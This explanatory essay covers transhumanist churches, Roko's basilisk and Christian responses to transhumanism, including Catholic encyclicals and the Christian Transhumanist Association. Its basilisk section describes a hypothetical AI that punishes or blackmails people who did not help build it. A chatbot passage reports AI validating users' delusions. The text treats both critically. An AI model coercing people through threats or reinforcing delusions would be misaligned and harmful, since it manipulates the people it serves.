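Prisco, a physicist and former manager at the European Space Agency, joined Terasem in 2011, after starting a church of his own. In 2008 he had helped to launch the Order of Cosmic Engineers, which called itself "the world's first UNreligion" and held its first large meeting inside the video game World of Warcraft. In October 2010 he announced its successor, the Turing Church, by video link to a conference in Utah. The name comes from the Church–Turing thesis, a principle about what computers can calculate, named after the mathematicians Alonzo Church and Alan Turing.

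The Turing Church, as described in the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Turing Church Timeline*, is closer to a discussion group than a congregation. It has no regular worship or prayer, and its first workshop, in November 2010, consisted of four hours of talks and discussion in a virtual world. In 2019 "editors" and "admins" ran it, among them a leading Mormon transhumanist and a leading Christian one. Prisco called it "a meta-religion, without central doctrine". Members hope to "find Gods, build Gods, become Gods" and to resurrect the dead with advanced science. In this view, God emerges from the universe's advanced civilisations and can act at any time, including now.

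Prisco has said he would accept the label "religious" if religion means looking for transcendence, meaning and purpose. His church would not qualify as a religion under a definition that requires worship. He still writes under its name, but according to the Project's profile, nearly all such groups are the work of one or a few people and may not outlive them.

### The Church of Perpetual Life

The Church of Perpetual Life looks much more like an ordinary church. Bill Faloon, a former mortician, founded it in Hollywood, Florida, with support from Saul Kent, a fellow campaigner for cryonics. It held its first service in November 2013, according to *Neal Van De Ree*, the Lifeboat Foundation's profile of the man who leads the services. Its symbol is a phoenix. Its prophet is Nikolai Fedorov, and it has adopted his "common task" of raising the dead. Members believe that the Creator planned for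 humans to achieve indefinite life.

Motherboard's *The Transhumanist Church That Has Faith in Technology* (2014) describes the church's most distinctive ritual, the Remembrance of the Resurrectables. Members lit candles for people whose bodies are in cryonic storage, while a screen showed facts about their "first life cycles" and "Forever Young" played. Van de Ree acknowledged that believing in indefinite life extension takes faith, since no existing technology can achieve it. He also argued that belonging to a close community helps people live longer, which gives those who hope to live forever a practical reason to go to church.

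Faloon and Kent had earlier founded the Life Extension Foundation, which sells dietary supplements, and the *Motherboard* reporter thought Faloon's talks sounded more like sales pitches than sermons. Van de Ree said the foundation had no link to the church, although both men helped to fund the church. Their commercial interest is a reason to be cautious about the health claims, but it doesn't show that the people lighting candles were insincere.

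The church has since moved to nearby Pompano Beach and still meets in person and online. It now often calls itself Perpetual Life, and says its members include Christians, Jews, Buddhists, Hindus and atheists, united by "Faith in Physical Immortality". Its events now include talks on reversing ageing, dinners and costume parties.

### Roko's basilisk

Prisco quotes a late friend, Dan Massey, who described Terasem's god as a being that humans will build and that can then "reach back through time" to make sure they do. In July 2010, a user called Roko posted a much nastier version of a similar idea on LessWrong, the discussion site that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded.

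The argument relies on a dispute in decision theory, the study of rational choice. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. In the version that LessWrong's *Roko’s basilisk* uses, both get $10 if they cooperate and $1 if they defect, but a player who defects against a cooperator gets $15 and leaves the other with nothing. Whatever the other player does, you gain by defecting, so standard theory recommends it. But suppose that the other player is an exact copy of you. You will both make the same choice, so cooperating gets you $10 and defecting gets you $1. Yudkowsky had proposed a theory on which agents who understand each other well enough can cooperate for this reason, even if they live at different times. Roko asked whether the same reasoning would also allow threats:

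1. Suppose that people will one day build a superintelligence that wants what is best for humanity.
2. The earlier it exists, the more good it can do, so it would want people in the past to have helped.
3. It cannot change the past, but people in the past may predict how it will reason and act on the prediction.
4. It therefore has a reason to be the kind of agent that punishes anyone who knew what was at stake and did not give all their spare income to the cause. If they have died, it could punish simulations of them.
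5. The threat works only on people who have thought of it, so they are the ones it would punish.

The last step gave the argument its name, Roko's basilisk, after the legendary reptile whose glance kills. Roko concluded that nobody should build an AI that reasons like this, not that everyone should start donating. He meant the argument as an objection to Yudkowsky's plans.

Most people on LessWrong rejected Roko's basilisk. The obvious objection is that once the AI exists, torturing people for what they did earlier uses resources and gains nothing. Yudkowsky could not rely on this alone, because similar reasoning would lead you to defect against your own copy, which his decision theory was designed to avoid. He put more weight on the argument that the threat works only if you can model the AI well enough to tell whether it would carry it out, and that an AI would do best to let you believe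 the threat and then not bother. He thought nobody on Earth knew enough to be blackmailed in this way, even if they tried. He added that a sensible agent would refuse to give in to such threats, which removes the point of making them, and that an AI that tortured people would not have humanity's values. The objection about knowledge seems the strongest, since it holds whichever decision theory is right.

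Critics often call the basilisk a version of Pascal's wager. Blaise Pascal argued in the seventeenth century that if there is any chance *p* that God exists, and God rewards believers with infinite happiness, then the expected value of belief is *p* × ∞. This is infinite however small *p* is, so belief is worth any finite sacrifice. In both arguments, a huge outcome makes up for a small probability. Both also face the objection that a different god or AI might punish people for supporting its rival.

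But Pascal wanted his readers to believe in God, whereas Roko wanted his to avoid building the AI. Pascal's readers are also no worse off for hearing about the wager, while the basilisk supposedly threatens only those who have heard of it. The basilisk is closer to the old joke in which a man learns from a missionary that God would not have condemned him for sins he knew nothing about, and asks why the missionary told him.

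The anthropologist Beth Singler, who has studied how people reacted to Roko's basilisk, recounts in *dont read this post* (2016) that Yudkowsky shut down the discussion within four hours, writing that the post had caused "actual psychological damage to at least some readers". The ban lasted more than five years and made the idea famous. Outsiders assumed that LessWrong's members believed the argument they were forbidden to discuss, and in 2014 *Slate* called it "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time". Yudkowsky later said he had never thought Roko was right, and had been angry that someone would publish an idea they believed was dangerous. The basilisk eventually reached celebrity gossip, and the New Statesman (2025) reports that Elon Musk and the musician Grimes bonded over a joke about it.

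Singler's paper *Roko’s Basilisk or Pascal’s?* treats the episode as "implicit religion", meaning religious patterns among people who consider themselves secular. She examines how a community that looks down on religion came to argue about an all-powerful judge, and how its members then set themselves apart from believers by dismissing the idea. This fairly describes the argument's form, but the episode is much weaker evidence of what people believed. Roko reported that one person had terrible nightmares about the basilisk, but fearing a possible AI is very different from worshipping it. According to LessWrong's account, which is admittedly the community's own, outside critics never produced evidence of wider belief beyond the ban itself.

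### Chatbots as spiritual guides

People can also treat AI as holy without joining a religious group. Singler (2020), in *Blessed by the algorithm*, collected tweets by people who said the algorithm had "blessed" them, for example with an empty row on a long flight. She sees the tweets as a sign that people think about AI in religious ways, though many of them may have been joking.

Because chatbots answer, people can use them in more personal ways. In *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026), Huang, Stodolska and Sultana analysed Reddit discussions in communities devoted to AI, mental health and religion. They found people using general-purpose chatbots for companionship, help in coping with distress, and reflection on moral, existential and spiritual questions. Users valued a listener who was always available, did not judge them and asked for nothing in return. Asking a chatbot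 about God is very different from believing that the chatbot is a god. Still, the risks the researchers list include dependency, the validation of delusions, and the possibility that AI could replace existing spiritual authorities. The discussions show that people use chatbots in these ways and what they say about it, but not how common such use is, and the researchers do not claim that Reddit users are typical.

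The evidence about people who worship AI, or come close, is mostly anecdotal. In May 2025 *Rolling Stone* published accounts from people who said that a partner or relative had come to believe ChatGPT was revealing cosmic secrets or had given them a sacred mission. Such accounts usually come from one side of a damaged relationship, and it is hard to tell whether the chatbot produced the belief or encouraged one that was already forming. They also can't be used to estimate how many people hold these beliefs.

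### How many people belong?

The organised groups have published few figures, and most of those count something looser than membership.

| Group | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Way of the Future | "A couple thousand" (2023) | Levandowski's own claim, unconfirmed |
| Way of the Future | 342 (2024) | Members of the Reddit group that Valentino found |
| Turing Church | 860 (2019) | Members of its Facebook group, according to the World Religions and Spirituality Project |
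| Church of Perpetual Life | About 500 (2014) | Van de Ree's count, which includes people who watch online |
| Terasem | None | Prisco calls it "small but growing" |

Without Levandowski's claim, the total is about 1,700, and it counts some people more than once. *In Memory of Mike Perry* (Cannon, 2026), for example, describes a cryonics advocate who belonged to Terasem, the Church of Perpetual Life, two similar societies, and the Christian and Mormon transhumanist associations. Joining a Facebook group also takes only one click, so regular participants across the four groups probably number in the hundreds. That would be well below the weekly attendance of 2,000 at which American researchers usually call a church a megachurch.

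These groups get disproportionate press coverage, partly because of who founded them. Levandowski was at the centre of one of Silicon Valley's biggest lawsuits when he gave his interviews, and a church that worships AI attracts headlines whether or not anyone attends it. His claim to have a couple of thousand followers was then reported more widely than any attempt to check it, including in Religion Watch's *On/File* (2023), a digest for people who track new religions.

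Writers also cite these groups as evidence of a wider trend. In 2022 the technology scholar Karsten Wendland told a German Catholic congress that belief in AI was gaining "more and more devotees and followers". His main example was Way of the Future, which had closed more than a year before and never had a known congregation. He may have been right about the trend, but the church was poor evidence for it. Chatbots already reach far more people than these groups ever have, so if a large religious following for AI develops, it will more likely begin in private conversations with chatbots than in a registered church.

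## Why does the Catholic Church oppose transhumanism while accepting new technology?

The Catholic Church has about 1.4 billion members, so its view of transhumanism reaches far more people than the new technological churches do. Its leaders agree with transhumanists that people can become more than they are now, but they deny that technology can bring this about, and they think transhumanists undervalue ordinary human life. They still welcome much technology. *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note on AI from two Vatican offices, says we should be glad that technology has "remedied countless evils which used to harm and limit human beings".

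Medicine also removes human limits, so the Church needs a way to tell good improvements from bad ones. Its recent documents only partly provide one.

### The three documents

The Church's most authoritative statement on transhumanism is *Magnifica Humanitas* (Leo XIV, 2026), an encyclical, which is a letter in which a pope teaches the whole Church. Released on 25 May 2026, it discusses transhumanism as part of a longer treatment of AI, work, truth and war. The Church expects Catholics to give such teaching serious assent, although popes rarely use encyclicals to define doctrine infallibly. Leo places the letter within Catholic social doctrine, which he describes as a source of principles, criteria and guidelines. He doesn't rule on particular drugs or devices.

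*Antiqua et Nova* ranks below an encyclical. The Vatican's offices for doctrine and for culture wrote it together. Pope Francis approved it on 14 January 2025 and ordered its publication. In a text also titled *Antiqua et nova*, the ethicist Alexander Filipović describes it as a summary of what popes and Vatican authorities had already said about AI. The Vatican document deals with transhumanism mainly in one endnote.

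The International Theological Commission's *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?*, published on 4 March 2026, has the least authority but the most detailed argument. The Commission is a panel of theologians who advise the doctrinal office, and its texts are not official Church teaching. The members approved this one unanimously, and Cardinal Víctor Manuel Fernández, who heads the office, obtained Leo's approval before authorising publication. Leo then quoted its sentence about living with both human greatness and limitation in his encyclical, so at least that sentence now has papal authority.

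The National Catholic Bioethics Center's *Bioethical Insights in Magnifica Humanitas* treats the three documents as one continuous critique. This is mostly right, but the documents use some terms differently. In *Antiqua et Nova*, posthumanists are people who think technology will change us until we are no longer really human. The Commission uses the term in a sense closer to the academic one.

### Presumption and escape

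The Commission starts from an observation that many transhumanists would accept, that human beings know they are finite and want more than a finite life can give them. It says people can respond by treating finite things as if they were ultimate, escaping into an imaginary infinity, or trying to come to terms with their limits. It recommends a fourth response, which is to live with the tension and hope that God will resolve it.

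The Commission then calls transhumanism a form of presumption, "both naive and arrogant", because it expects from human effort what only God can give. Transhumanists keep the human individual at the centre and hope that technology will make that individual immortal. The Commission calls posthumanism a form of escape. Posthumanists, as it uses the term, give up on the human being as something distinct and let the line between people and machines dissolve, rather than trying to make the human being infinite. These two criticisms resemble an older pairing in Catholic moral theology, which counts presumption and despair as the two sins against hope.

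The distinction is a good one, but the Commission doesn't keep to it when criticising the two movements. It accuses both of resenting the human condition and seeing the body as an obstacle, and compares them to the ancient Gnostics. Krueger had already rejected the Gnostic comparison for Moravec, Kurzweil and Minsky. The charge fits many academic posthumanists even less well. N. Katherine Hayles, for example, wrote *How We Became Posthuman* (1999) largely to criticise the idea that a mind could exist without a body.

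The Commission makes the complaint better when it discusses cosmetic surgery, objecting that people come to think of themselves as owning a body instead of being one. Someone can think of their body that way without resenting it, as a car owner can be fond of a car and still replace it. Unlike Catholics, Kurzweil and Moravec do seem to think of bodies this way.

### Leo's argument

The encyclical is not a formal treatise, but its case against transhumanism comes down to something like this:

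1. If people treat the human being as something to perfect or surpass, they will more easily accept that some lives are less useful, desirable or worthy.
2. Compassion, generosity, love and worship grow largely within human limits, so people who tried to escape every limit would lose much of what makes life good.
3. People are called to go beyond themselves, but this means sharing in the life of God, which no created power can achieve.
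4. So the attempt to surpass humanity by technology endangers the weak and gives up real goods, and it cannot provide the fulfilment it promises.

Only the third step requires belief in God. A commentary in the National Catholic Register's *Magnifica Humanitas* suggests this order is deliberate. John Paul II began with God becoming man, but Leo thinks he must first remind people that being human is worth something, or they won't see why God would want to become human.

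Leo says the key issue is the vision behind a technology rather than its use as such. He says that humanity "must never be replaced or surpassed", but in the next sentence he accepts technology that relieves suffering and opens new possibilities, as long as people keep their capacity for relationship and love.

### Would some lives come to seem less worthy?

This is partly a prediction about how people will behave, so evidence could count for or against it. Leo supports it with Paul VI's warning that scientific advances turn against humanity unless moral progress accompanies them. He could also have cited Julian Huxley's eugenics.

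More recent evidence is mixed. Denmark has offered prenatal screening to all pregnant women since 2004, and the great majority of parents who learn that a fetus has Down's syndrome choose abortion. A Catholic will see this as what Leo fears. Yet in the same period, people with disabilities gained legal protection, schooling and medical care in many countries. It seems that respect for people with a condition can grow even as the ability to prevent it spreads.

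Wanting to improve an ability also doesn't imply contempt for people who lack it. Parents can teach their children to read without thinking that illiterate people are worth less. Orban (2026) advocates both human enhancement and rights for AI, but in *Where the Pope is right about AI* he agrees with Leo about human worth. He says that if some measure shows that people are worthless, the measure is wrong. He also defends a "right to non-adoption", which would let people live with dignity without enhancing themselves in a world that expects them to.

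Catholics have two replies. One is that good intentions like Orban's need a foundation. In the Vatican note on AI, a person's worth comes from being made in the image of God, so it doesn't depend on ability, and an unborn child or an unconscious person has as much of it as anyone. Orban grounds dignity in evolution and in the abundance technology makes possible. It is hard to see how either could guarantee equal worth to someone who is weak and expensive to care for, though other secular accounts of dignity might do better.

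The other reply is about institutions. The Commission fears a division between an enhanced class and a "primitive" humanity which that class regards as doomed. It points out that societies build hospitals and schools because people share needs. If the richest people no longer fell ill, they might well lose interest in paying for hospitals. This worry is more specific and more persuasive than Leo's. But it supports giving everyone access to enhancements at least as well as it supports rejecting them, and new medical treatments often start out expensive too.

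Leo's prediction is most convincing when applied to proposals to improve the human species, because people have tried that before with terrible results. It is much less convincing when applied to an adult who wants a better memory and thinks no worse of neighbours who lack one.

### Do love and compassion depend on limits?

Leo writes that humanity flourishes "not despite limitations, but often through them". He says that in illness, old age, rejection, bereavement and failure, people can discover a new wisdom and feel the closeness of others and of God. He goes further, saying that eliminating suffering entirely would also extinguish love and desire, since anyone who loves can be hurt. According to The Catholic Herald (2026), Cardinal Fernández made the same point when he presented the encyclical. At the same launch, the theologian Anna Rowlands (2026) more cautiously described limits as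 part of how people learn compassion, generosity and healthy dependence on one another.

The obvious objection comes from medicine. Smallpox killed some 300 million people in the twentieth century before public health workers eradicated it, and nobody thinks the world became less loving as a result. Parents once expected to lose some of their children, and those who no longer do love theirs no less. Orban raises a version of this objection when he mentions parents who keep their children from modern medical treatment. But Leo does not oppose such treatment, since he says it is right to try to relieve suffering.

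Leo's claim must therefore be about limits in general, not each limit separately, and read that way it is quite plausible. A being that nothing could hurt, that needed nobody and could lose nothing, would have little reason to be grateful or brave. But technology is unlikely to produce such a being. Somebody who lived for 500 years could still lose a friend, fail at their work or fall in love with the wrong person, and so could an uploaded mind. The argument is therefore a strong objection only to a life without any limits, which is probably impossible, and a weak one to a life with fewer of them.

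Catholic teaching about heaven raises a further problem. The Book of Revelation promises an end to death, mourning and pain, and Catholics believe that love will be perfect in heaven, so love cannot require suffering as such. A Catholic can reasonably answer that people learn to love through their limits in this life, and that the saints remain creatures who depend on God. This answer fits Rowlands's wording better than Leo's stronger statement about extinguishing love. But it makes suffering a means of learning, and leaves open whether people could learn the same things with less suffering.

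Orban asks whether the limits of the human form are a law of nature or only "a contingent constraint we have mistaken for one". He compares the Church's stance to its condemnation of Galileo, which he says the Church took 500 years to regret (it was closer to 360). The comparison is weak because Galileo's dispute with the Church was about how the planets move, which astronomers could settle by observation. Leo could accept that every human limit is contingent and still think some of them are good for us.

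### Why technology cannot take the place of grace

Finally, Leo refuses to let technologists alone define "more than human", because Christians have long had their own account of it in the doctrine of theosis. He quotes the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas, who said that this change "surpasses every capability of created nature". The distance between a finite creature and God is infinite, so only God can cross it, and he does so by grace, a gift that nobody earns.

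The Church's objection would stand even if the technology worked. If engineers ended ageing and built a mind a million times more intelligent than ours, both achievements would still be finite. A million is no closer to infinity than one is, so on Aquinas's view the new mind would need grace as much as we do. The Commission therefore separates two meanings of "surpassing". It approves of openness to what lies beyond human nature but rejects attempts to replace that nature. It calls the Christian hope of deification "the exact opposite of transhumanist self-deification".

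If Catholics are right about God, nobody will find salvation in a computer, but enhancement could still be acceptable. A person who takes a drug to concentrate better can still pray, and the drug might even help them do it. *Antiqua et Nova* calls it idolatry to put something we have made in God's place, and adds that people who do so end up worshipping themselves. That criticism applies to Levandowski's Way of the Future, but not to the many transhumanists who want a longer life and aren't looking for a god. Christian transhumanists go further and think grace and technology can work together. *On the Magnificence of Humanity*, a Christian transhumanist's reply to the encyclical, also speaks of becoming "more than human" through faith, hope and love, without escaping humanity.

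The Church's objection to enhancement itself depends on a further claim, that we do not fully own our bodies. *Communion and Stewardship*, an earlier text by the same Commission, defends this claim most fully. The Vatican (2004) published it with the permission of Cardinal Joseph Ratzinger, the future Benedict XVI. It argues that people may dispose freely of things that are only useful, but not of things that are good in themselves. In the Commission's view, the body is good in itself because God made human beings in his image in body as well as soul. We are its stewards and must answer to God for what we do with it. The Commission anticipates that Christians who call humans "co-creators" with God might use the phrase to justify managing human evolution. It rejects this use because it would give us full rights over our own biology.

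### Healing and enhancing

As stewards of their bodies, people may still repair them. The 2004 Vatican text sets out a "principle of totality and integrity", which doctors rely on whenever they amputate a limb. Doctors may sacrifice a lower function only to help the whole person function better, and they must try to make up for the loss. They may sacrifice a fundamental human faculty only to save life. The operation must deal with the part of the body that is diseased or endangers life, there must be no other way to preserve life, the chance of success must be proportionate to the drawbacks, and the patient must consent.

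The Church has given more definite answers on genetics. The Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith, as the Church's doctrinal office was then called, issued *Dignitas Personae* (2008), an instruction on bioethics. According to the Nathaniel Centre's summary, also titled *Dignitas Personae*, the instruction accepts gene therapy on ordinary body cells in principle, if the purpose is strictly to treat disease. It rejects gene therapy whose changes patients would pass on to their children, but only "in its current state", as quoted in EWTN's *Reflection on Dignitatis Personae*. The objection is to the risks, so safer methods might one day answer it. The theologians of 2004 had already said that inherited gene therapy would be acceptable in itself, and even suggested treating the stem cells that produce a man's sperm, so that he could father healthy children in the usual way.

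*Dignitas Personae* objects to genetic enhancement because it "would promote a eugenic mentality" and stigmatise people who lack the favoured qualities. Leo later made a similar argument about transhumanism in general. The Vatican text of 2004 adds that parents who redesign a child violate the freedom of someone who had no say. It also calls a superhuman with new spiritual faculties "unthinkable", because God gives the soul and engineers cannot alter it. Taken strictly, this last point means that such a being is impossible, so it gives little reason to forbid anyone to make one.

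The line between healing and enhancing is much less clear than these rulings suggest. In 2026 the Commission defined enhancement as improving abilities beyond "what is considered normal or average". By that standard, a vaccine is arguably an enhancement, since it gives people an immunity most would otherwise lack. Yet the Commission praises disease prevention in the same document. A Catholic can reply that a vaccine protects health, which belongs to human nature, whereas an enhancement adds something that does not. That test is better than comparison with the average, but it requires a list of what belongs to human nature, which the documents don't provide.

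The Commission's 2004 and 2026 documents also differ on disability. In 2004 the Commission wrote that gene therapy for Down's syndrome would help a person express a "real identity" that a defective gene had blocked. In 2026 it wrote that disability can appear "an inescapable element" of a person's identity and is a possible source of wisdom and beauty. If the later view is right, a cure would remove part of who the person is as well as an obstacle. The Commission admits that this is "very delicate ground" and needs more thought.

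### Living longer and uploading

None of these texts sets a maximum age or forbids a drug that slows ageing. The Commission rejects technological immortality as a goal, and Leo complains that people see old age "primarily as a defect to be corrected". But a drug that slowed ageing would probably work partly by delaying cancer, heart disease and dementia, which Catholic hospitals already try to do. The Church also does not tell people to live as long as they can. Under the rule of proportion in the 2004 text, patients may refuse extraordinary treatment when the harm outweighs the benefit, even if they die sooner. Catholics can use this rule to judge a particular treatment, but not to decide whether 150 years would be too long to live.

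Their account of the person leads to a much firmer answer about mind uploading, although no text formally bans it. The Commission says the idea behind uploading treats self-awareness as a set of information that could be moved to something more durable than flesh. Catholics hold that the soul makes matter into a living human body, and that the two form "a single nature", in the words of the Vatican note on AI. On this view, copying the information in a brain would copy neither the soul nor the body. The result might talk exactly like the dead person, but it would be a different person or not a person at all.

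Catholics believe that the soul survives death without a body and waits for the resurrection, so they can't say that a person needs a working brain at every moment. They argue instead, against Moravec and Kurzweil, that a person is not a pattern in the brain and that the soul is incomplete without the body. No brain scan could show which side is right. The documents also don't discuss the harder case in which surgeons replace a living brain with electronics one cell at a time.

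### An implant that restores memory and then improves it

A stroke might leave a 68-year-old retired teacher unable to form new memories, and surgeons might offer her an implant that takes over the work of the damaged tissue. Catholic reasoning clearly supports this because the implant restores a mental function, she consents, and the surgeons sacrifice nothing healthy. The implant also serves the relationships that Leo wants technology to serve, since she could remember what her grandchildren told her yesterday.

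A year later, a software update would let her remember as well as she did at 25. Whether this is healing is unclear. The update would restore what she has lost, but it would also make her memory exceptional for someone of 68. The Commission's definition doesn't specify whether to compare her with her younger self or with other people her age. Most Catholics would probably accept the update, since doctors routinely replace worn hips and cloudy lenses in people her age.

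The next update would let her recall every page she reads and every conversation she has. This is clearly an enhancement, but the best Catholic arguments against genetic enhancement do not apply to it. She is choosing for herself, she won't pass the change on to anyone, and she can switch it off. A perfect memory is not a new spiritual faculty either. The Commission mentions electronic devices in the body as one form of enhancement, but instead of giving a rule, it asks "Up to what point is it permissible" to enhance performance and overcome limits.

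The remaining question is how the implant would affect her life. Leo repeats John Paul II's test of whether a technology makes life "more human" in every aspect. If she used her new memory to teach children who had nobody else to help them, that would count in its favour. If employers began to demand the implant and treated people without it as slow, Leo's warning about lesser lives would have come true. The implant might also make it harder to forgive, since she would remember every insult word for word. The Commission says that computers "do not remember; they merely store data", whereas human memory helps people find meaning in their past. Two thoughtful Catholics could weigh all this and disagree, and the documents would not show either to be unfaithful.

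Finally, the clinic might offer to save the contents of the implant and run them on a server after her death. Here too, the two Catholics would agree that her family could keep the recording as they might keep her letters, but that they would be wrong to think she was still alive in it.

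## How do Protestant and Orthodox Christians disagree about transhumanism?

Protestant and Orthodox Christians have no pope to rule on transhumanism. Protestants argue mostly about whether a Christian can be a transhumanist. Orthodox Christians believe that God wants to make human beings godlike, so they disagree with transhumanists about how this happens.

### The Christian Transhumanist Association

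Micah Redding, a software developer and evangelical, called for an association of Christian transhumanists in July 2013, and 24 people signed a statement of interest. According to the Christian Transhumanist Association's own history, Tennessee recognised it as a legal body in May 2014, and about 14 people became founding members during a recruitment drive in February 2015. Its first major donation, later that year, was $1,200 for a project that keeps newborn babies warm.

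The present size of the Christian Transhumanist Association is hard to establish. According to its website, free members join an email list, and only voting members pay. Jonathan Gunnell, the association's vice-president, says most members attend mainstream churches, citing an unpublished internal survey that put the figure at about 75 percent. He was writing in *Humanity 2.0?*, a discussion paper released on 17 October 2025 by ISCAST, an Australian organisation for Christianity and science. ISCAST takes no side in the paper, and each chapter gives only its writer's views.

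The Christian Transhumanist Association's main text is a five-point Affirmation from March 2016. It begins with the belief that God is renewing creation, including humanity, and that Christ calls people to join in by working against illness, hunger, oppression, injustice and death. The next three points endorse growth in every part of human life, trace science and technology to the image of God, and repeat Jesus's commands to love God and one's neighbour. Only the fifth sounds transhumanist. The 2016 version says that technology coupled with following Christ "will empower us to become more human". The current *Christian Transhumanist Affirmation* says more cautiously that this combination "can empower us to grow into our identity as humans" made in God's image.

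The founders' first reason for this was healing. Their early statements say that Christ told his followers to heal, feed and restore life, and that this work has always led Christians to medical invention. Gunnell adds that transhumanist aims could come straight from the Bible, which promises sight to the blind and a time when no infant will live only a few days.

A second reason comes from the Lutheran theologian Philip Hefner, who calls humans "created co-creators". In *Religious Transhumanism 4. Evangelical?* (2022), an interview on the religion site Patheos, Redding agrees with Hefner that people express the image of God when they make things. He points out that we are the only species able to deflect an asteroid, and thinks that, according to Genesis, we were put here to do that kind of thing.

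Christian transhumanists can also appeal to the resurrection, since the apostle Paul told the Corinthians that the dead will rise imperishable and that "we shall all be changed". If God intends to transform the human body, its present form can't be sacred in every detail. This is a good answer to Christians who think any change to the body is wrong, but it doesn't show that people should make the changes themselves.

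### Winyard's criticism of the Affirmation

David Winyard, an engineer who wrote his doctoral dissertation on Christianity and transhumanism, was a founding member of the association in 2015. Five years later he published one of the most detailed criticisms of it, *Transhumanism: Christian Destiny or Distraction?* (Winyard, 2020), in the journal of the American Scientific Affiliation, a society of Christians in science.

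Winyard says the first four points of the Affirmation are ordinary Christian beliefs, which he held through a long career in engineering without thinking of himself as a transhumanist. The fifth point uses the phrase "become more human", and he writes that "No CTA member that I asked could explain it." If it means recovering what people lost in the fall of Adam and Eve, he argues, that is the work of the Holy Spirit, and no device can do it. If it means gaining new abilities through invention, Christians have done that for centuries, and nearly everyone is a transhumanist.

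The association could readily accept the second meaning. Its history describes Christian transhumanism as a modern name for a 2,000-year-old stream of thought, and Redding says Christians have always used technology, from the farming behind the bread and wine of communion to hospitals and the printing press. But this meaning makes the label nearly useless, because it would fit Winyard as well as Redding. Transhumanists differ from other people in supporting radical changes such as ending ageing, and the Affirmation says very little about those. The rewording of its fifth point removed the phrase Winyard disliked but did not fill this gap.

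He also complains that the association asks its members to believe too little. It has no statement of faith, and many of its members are Mormons, who cannot accept the historic creeds. It also welcomes atheists who value Jesus's teaching. This would be a serious fault in a church, but Redding describes Christian transhumanism as a "conversation", and people don't need to share a creed to have one. When the association introduced the Affirmation, it called the text a "living document" and said it was not seeking "legalistic agreement".

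Winyard's claim that the association minimises sin is better supported. The Affirmation lists five evils to work against, and sin is not one of them.

### Does transhumanism underestimate sin?

Ted Peters, a Lutheran theologian, bases his case mainly on this, although he sits on the association's academic advisory council and supports much of its work. In *Christian Transhumanism and Transhumanist Christianity* (Peters, 2024), he argues that transhumanists overlook original sin, the lasting human tendency to turn away from God and do harm. Cleverer people with better tools can do more good or more damage, and greater intelligence doesn't make them choose the good. Ending death would not help either, because it would produce an "unredeemed immortality" in which people remained estranged from God for ever.

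The point about damage doesn't depend on theology, since people who worry that better biology will lead to worse weapons reason in much the same way. It is a strong objection to the hope that technology will deliver a perfect world, but a much weaker one to any particular enhancement. Penicillin also lengthened the lives of sinners, and Peters does not object to it. He says he will cheer transhumanists on as long as they make the world healthier.

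A transhumanist might answer that some of our worst tendencies have biological causes, so medicine could weaken them. Gunnell, the association's vice-president, thinks this may be partly possible, and notes that genes account for perhaps half the risk of alcoholism. But he calls the complete removal of sin "at best wishful thinking", so he largely agrees with Peters. If sin is separation from God, as Peters believes, a drug that made people less violent would not cure it, though it would still benefit their potential victims.

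Peters also prefers the name "transhumanist Christianity" to "Christian transhumanism". In "Christian transhumanism", he says, transhumanism is the noun and "bears the weight", so Christian belief has to fit around it. In transhumanist Christianity, theologians would examine each technology and accept or reject it according to the Christian mission. They would thank God for human creativity, treat technology only as a means, and rely on grace for salvation.

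The new name fits the association's stated principles quite well, since they already put following Christ first, but it is unlikely to satisfy critics who reject any combination of Christianity and transhumanism. Peters quotes the writer Wesley J. Smith, who argued in 2022 that a person can no more be a Christian transhumanist than a Christian Muslim. Russell Moore, then head of the Southern Baptists' ethics commission, compared the idea to "a carnivorous vegan society", according to God Reports' *'Christian transhumanist' engages scientists about the future*. Both men take transhumanism to include the belief that people can conquer death by their own efforts, and Smith adds materialism. Christians can't accept transhumanism defined that way. But James Hughes defines it only as the view that people should use technology to transcend the limits of body and brain, which a Christian can believe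 without contradiction.

The ISCAST paper contains a more useful version of the objection. Gunnell sorts the association's Christian critics into four groups: fundamentalists, people who expect the rapture soon, campaigners for social justice, and "bioconservatives", who are wary of altering human nature. He considers the last group the most serious challenge. Drawing on an essay by ISCAST's director, Chris Mulherin, he reports their concerns that genetic changes cannot reverse the fall, that Christians hope for a resurrected body and are not just "terabytes of information", and that prolonging life is good "but not at all costs". Gunnell calls such concerns valid but doesn't accept them as reasons to delay progress. He doesn't say how to decide when a concern is serious enough to stop a project.

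He answers the campaigners for social justice that new technology reaches the rich first and then spreads, as mobile phones did. That is true of goods that factories can mass-produce cheaply, but a treatment that needs a surgical team for each patient might stay expensive for much longer.

### Resurrection and uploading

Gunnell thinks hopes of uploading have no philosophical foundation yet, so here he sides with Peters and Winyard against Kurzweil and Moravec. Gunnell, Peters and Winyard all consider the body essential to being human.

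The first difference between resurrection and uploading is that God raises the dead, who can do nothing to help, whereas engineers would carry out an upload. In *Humanity, Hope, and the Future* (Walker, 2025), the Southern Baptist ethicist Andrew Walker contrasts an eternal life that God gives with one that people engineer. Winyard grants that Jesus's risen body was "enhanced", to use the transhumanists' word, but he attributes this to a miracle. A Christian transhumanist can accept all of this and still want medicine to delay death, just as a farmer who expects a new heaven and a new earth still plants a crop.

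Christians and uploaders also disagree about whether the body matters. Peters quotes Moravec, who predicted that a mind freed from every trace of its body would be "hardly human" but did not see this as a reason to avoid becoming one. Winyard replies that God judged bodily life "very good" and that Christ kept a human body after his resurrection. Putting the upload in a robot would not answer this objection. In John's Gospel the risen Jesus still has his wounds, which most Christians have taken to mean that the body that died is the one that rises, however much it changes.

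The hardest issue is whether the same person survives. A computer could run two copies of an uploaded mind, and they could not both be the original, which suggests that copying a mind does not preserve the person. Walker can explain survival simply, because he believes an immortal soul carries the person from death to resurrection. Survival is harder to explain for Christians who doubt that the soul can exist apart from the body. The physicist and Anglican priest John Polkinghorne thought of the soul as a pattern of information that God remembers after death and embodies again. Christians who agree with him can't reject uploading merely because it copies a pattern. They would have to say that only God can preserve the pattern well enough, or that only God has the authority to restore it.

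*Why Christians Should Not Embrace Extreme Transhumanism* (2025), an article in *Christian Bioethics*, considers a case in which surgeons replace a living person's organic parts with inorganic ones, without making a copy. The article treats each human person as bound up with an animal made of organic parts, so enough replacements could kill the animal and end the person's life too. The surgeons could not excuse this death as a side effect, because the procedure itself consists of taking the animal apart. The person would pass into the state between death and resurrection, even if the machine left behind kept talking as before.

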